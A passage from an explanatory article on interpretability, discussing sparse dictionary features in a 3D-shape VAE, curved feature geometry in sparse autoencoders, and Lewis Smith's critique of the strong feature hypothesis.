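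Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied this tool to a VAE for three-dimensional shapes in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*. The VAE represents each object by 4,096 latent vectors of 64 numbers, each belonging to a point on the object. Miao and colleagues learned a dictionary of 512 vectors from 53,000 objects, with about eight active in each latent vector. Many of the dictionary vectors marked positions. Each of these was active in certain stripes of the object and inactive elsewhere, rather than growing steadily along an axis.

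They then removed features gradually and decoded the results. If feature $j$ has the vector $w_j$ and the activation $a_j$, removing a share $t$ of it gives

$$z' = z - t\,a_j w_j$$

Replacing one position feature with another moved parts of an object while preserving their local form. In one example, parts of the object disappeared from one region and appeared in another without passing through the space between. Across 848,000 feature removals, the error typically changed slowly at first, rose quickly around a transition point, and then levelled off. The rise was sharpest for the features that mattered most to the reconstruction.

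This account predicts that a small $\alpha$ does little, a slightly larger one changes the image suddenly, and further increases have no added effect. A smooth traversal, such as a smile that broadens evenly, would be evidence against this account.

Its prediction for angles follows from the number of vectors, since 512 vectors cannot all be perpendicular in 64 dimensions. For any $n$ vectors in $d$ dimensions, the average squared cosine between different vectors is at least

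$$\frac{n - d}{d\,(n - 1)}$$

With $n = 512$ and $d = 64$, this is 0.0137, or a typical cosine magnitude of 0.12. Many pairs must deviate from a right angle simply because there are more directions than dimensions, so such a deviation doesn't show how their concepts relate. Random vectors in 64 dimensions would have nearly the same typical cosine magnitude, 0.125.

The switch-like behaviour may come from the decoder rather than the latent code. The decoder's output, whether a point lies inside or outside the object, is nearly binary, so even a smooth change in the code could change the shape suddenly. Removing random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect is specific to the features. Miao and colleagues also found that the transition came earlier or later for less important features. They speculate that the model shifts interference onto these features.

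### Curved features

A sparse autoencoder can also make a continuous quantity look discrete. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an article by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes three ways in which straight directions can represent a curved surface. In "shattering", each direction covers one small spot. In "compact capture", a few shared directions act as coordinates for the whole surface. "Dilution" is in between, and its directions cover overlapping regions of different sizes. All three appeared in tests on artificial data, and dilution appeared in real networks. In a language model, for example, separate features for cold weather and extreme heat were active at opposite ends of one curve for temperature.

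The stripes in the 3D shapes could be tiles of this kind, covering a position that the VAE represents continuously. We cannot tell from the dictionary alone, because it allows only a few vectors to be active at a time.

If a feature is curved, a straight edit works only close to the starting point. Suppose that a model stores an object's orientation as a position on a circle of radius 1. A step of length 1 from (1, 0) along the tangent leads to (1, 1), which is 45 degrees around the circle but 41% too far from its centre. No step along the tangent, however long, turns the object by more than 90 degrees. Curvature may also explain why the colour edits disturbed textures at large offsets, although other explanations are possible. A better edit would follow the circle, as Pach and colleagues did when they rotated hues.

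The angles between directions also mean something different here. At opposite points of the circle, the steps that turn the object clockwise have a cosine of −1, so they look like opposite concepts, although both are the same edit applied to different images. Two tiles that lie close together have a high cosine because they cover neighbouring values of one attribute. It is then more useful to study the whole group of directions and the shape they cover.

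### Computation without a matching direction

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, which is mainly about language models, Lewis Smith accepts the weak hypothesis that networks represent some quantities as straight directions. Smith questions the broader, strong hypothesis that a network's entire computation consists of operations on such directions. Researchers who try to explain a model by listing its features often also assume that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand on its own. Finding many good directions supports the weak hypothesis but does little to establish the strong one.

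Smith argues that the meaning of a direction depends on how the rest of the network uses it, so it may vary with the context. He also argues that a sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary does not necessarily describe the model better. For example, a model might represent three colours and three shapes with six directions, but a large sparse autoencoder could learn nine, one for each combination, such as a red circle. An edit along one of these nine would work well, even though the model handles colour and shape separately.

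Smith's broadest argument, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can follow a rule without storing it separately. A chess program may move its knights correctly because many small procedures work together, with no direction that represents the rule. Explaining the behaviour by a feature would also leave unexplained how the network computes that feature. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that the title should simply have said the strong hypothesis is wrong.

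On this view, some directions will support reliable edits, but the list of directions will be incomplete no matter how many are found. The angles between them describe only the part of the model that the list covers. For example, a face decoder might draw both eyes at matching heights in every image because of how its weights work together. If the heights always matched in the training photographs, the latent code would not need to record whether they match, and there would be no direction to find.
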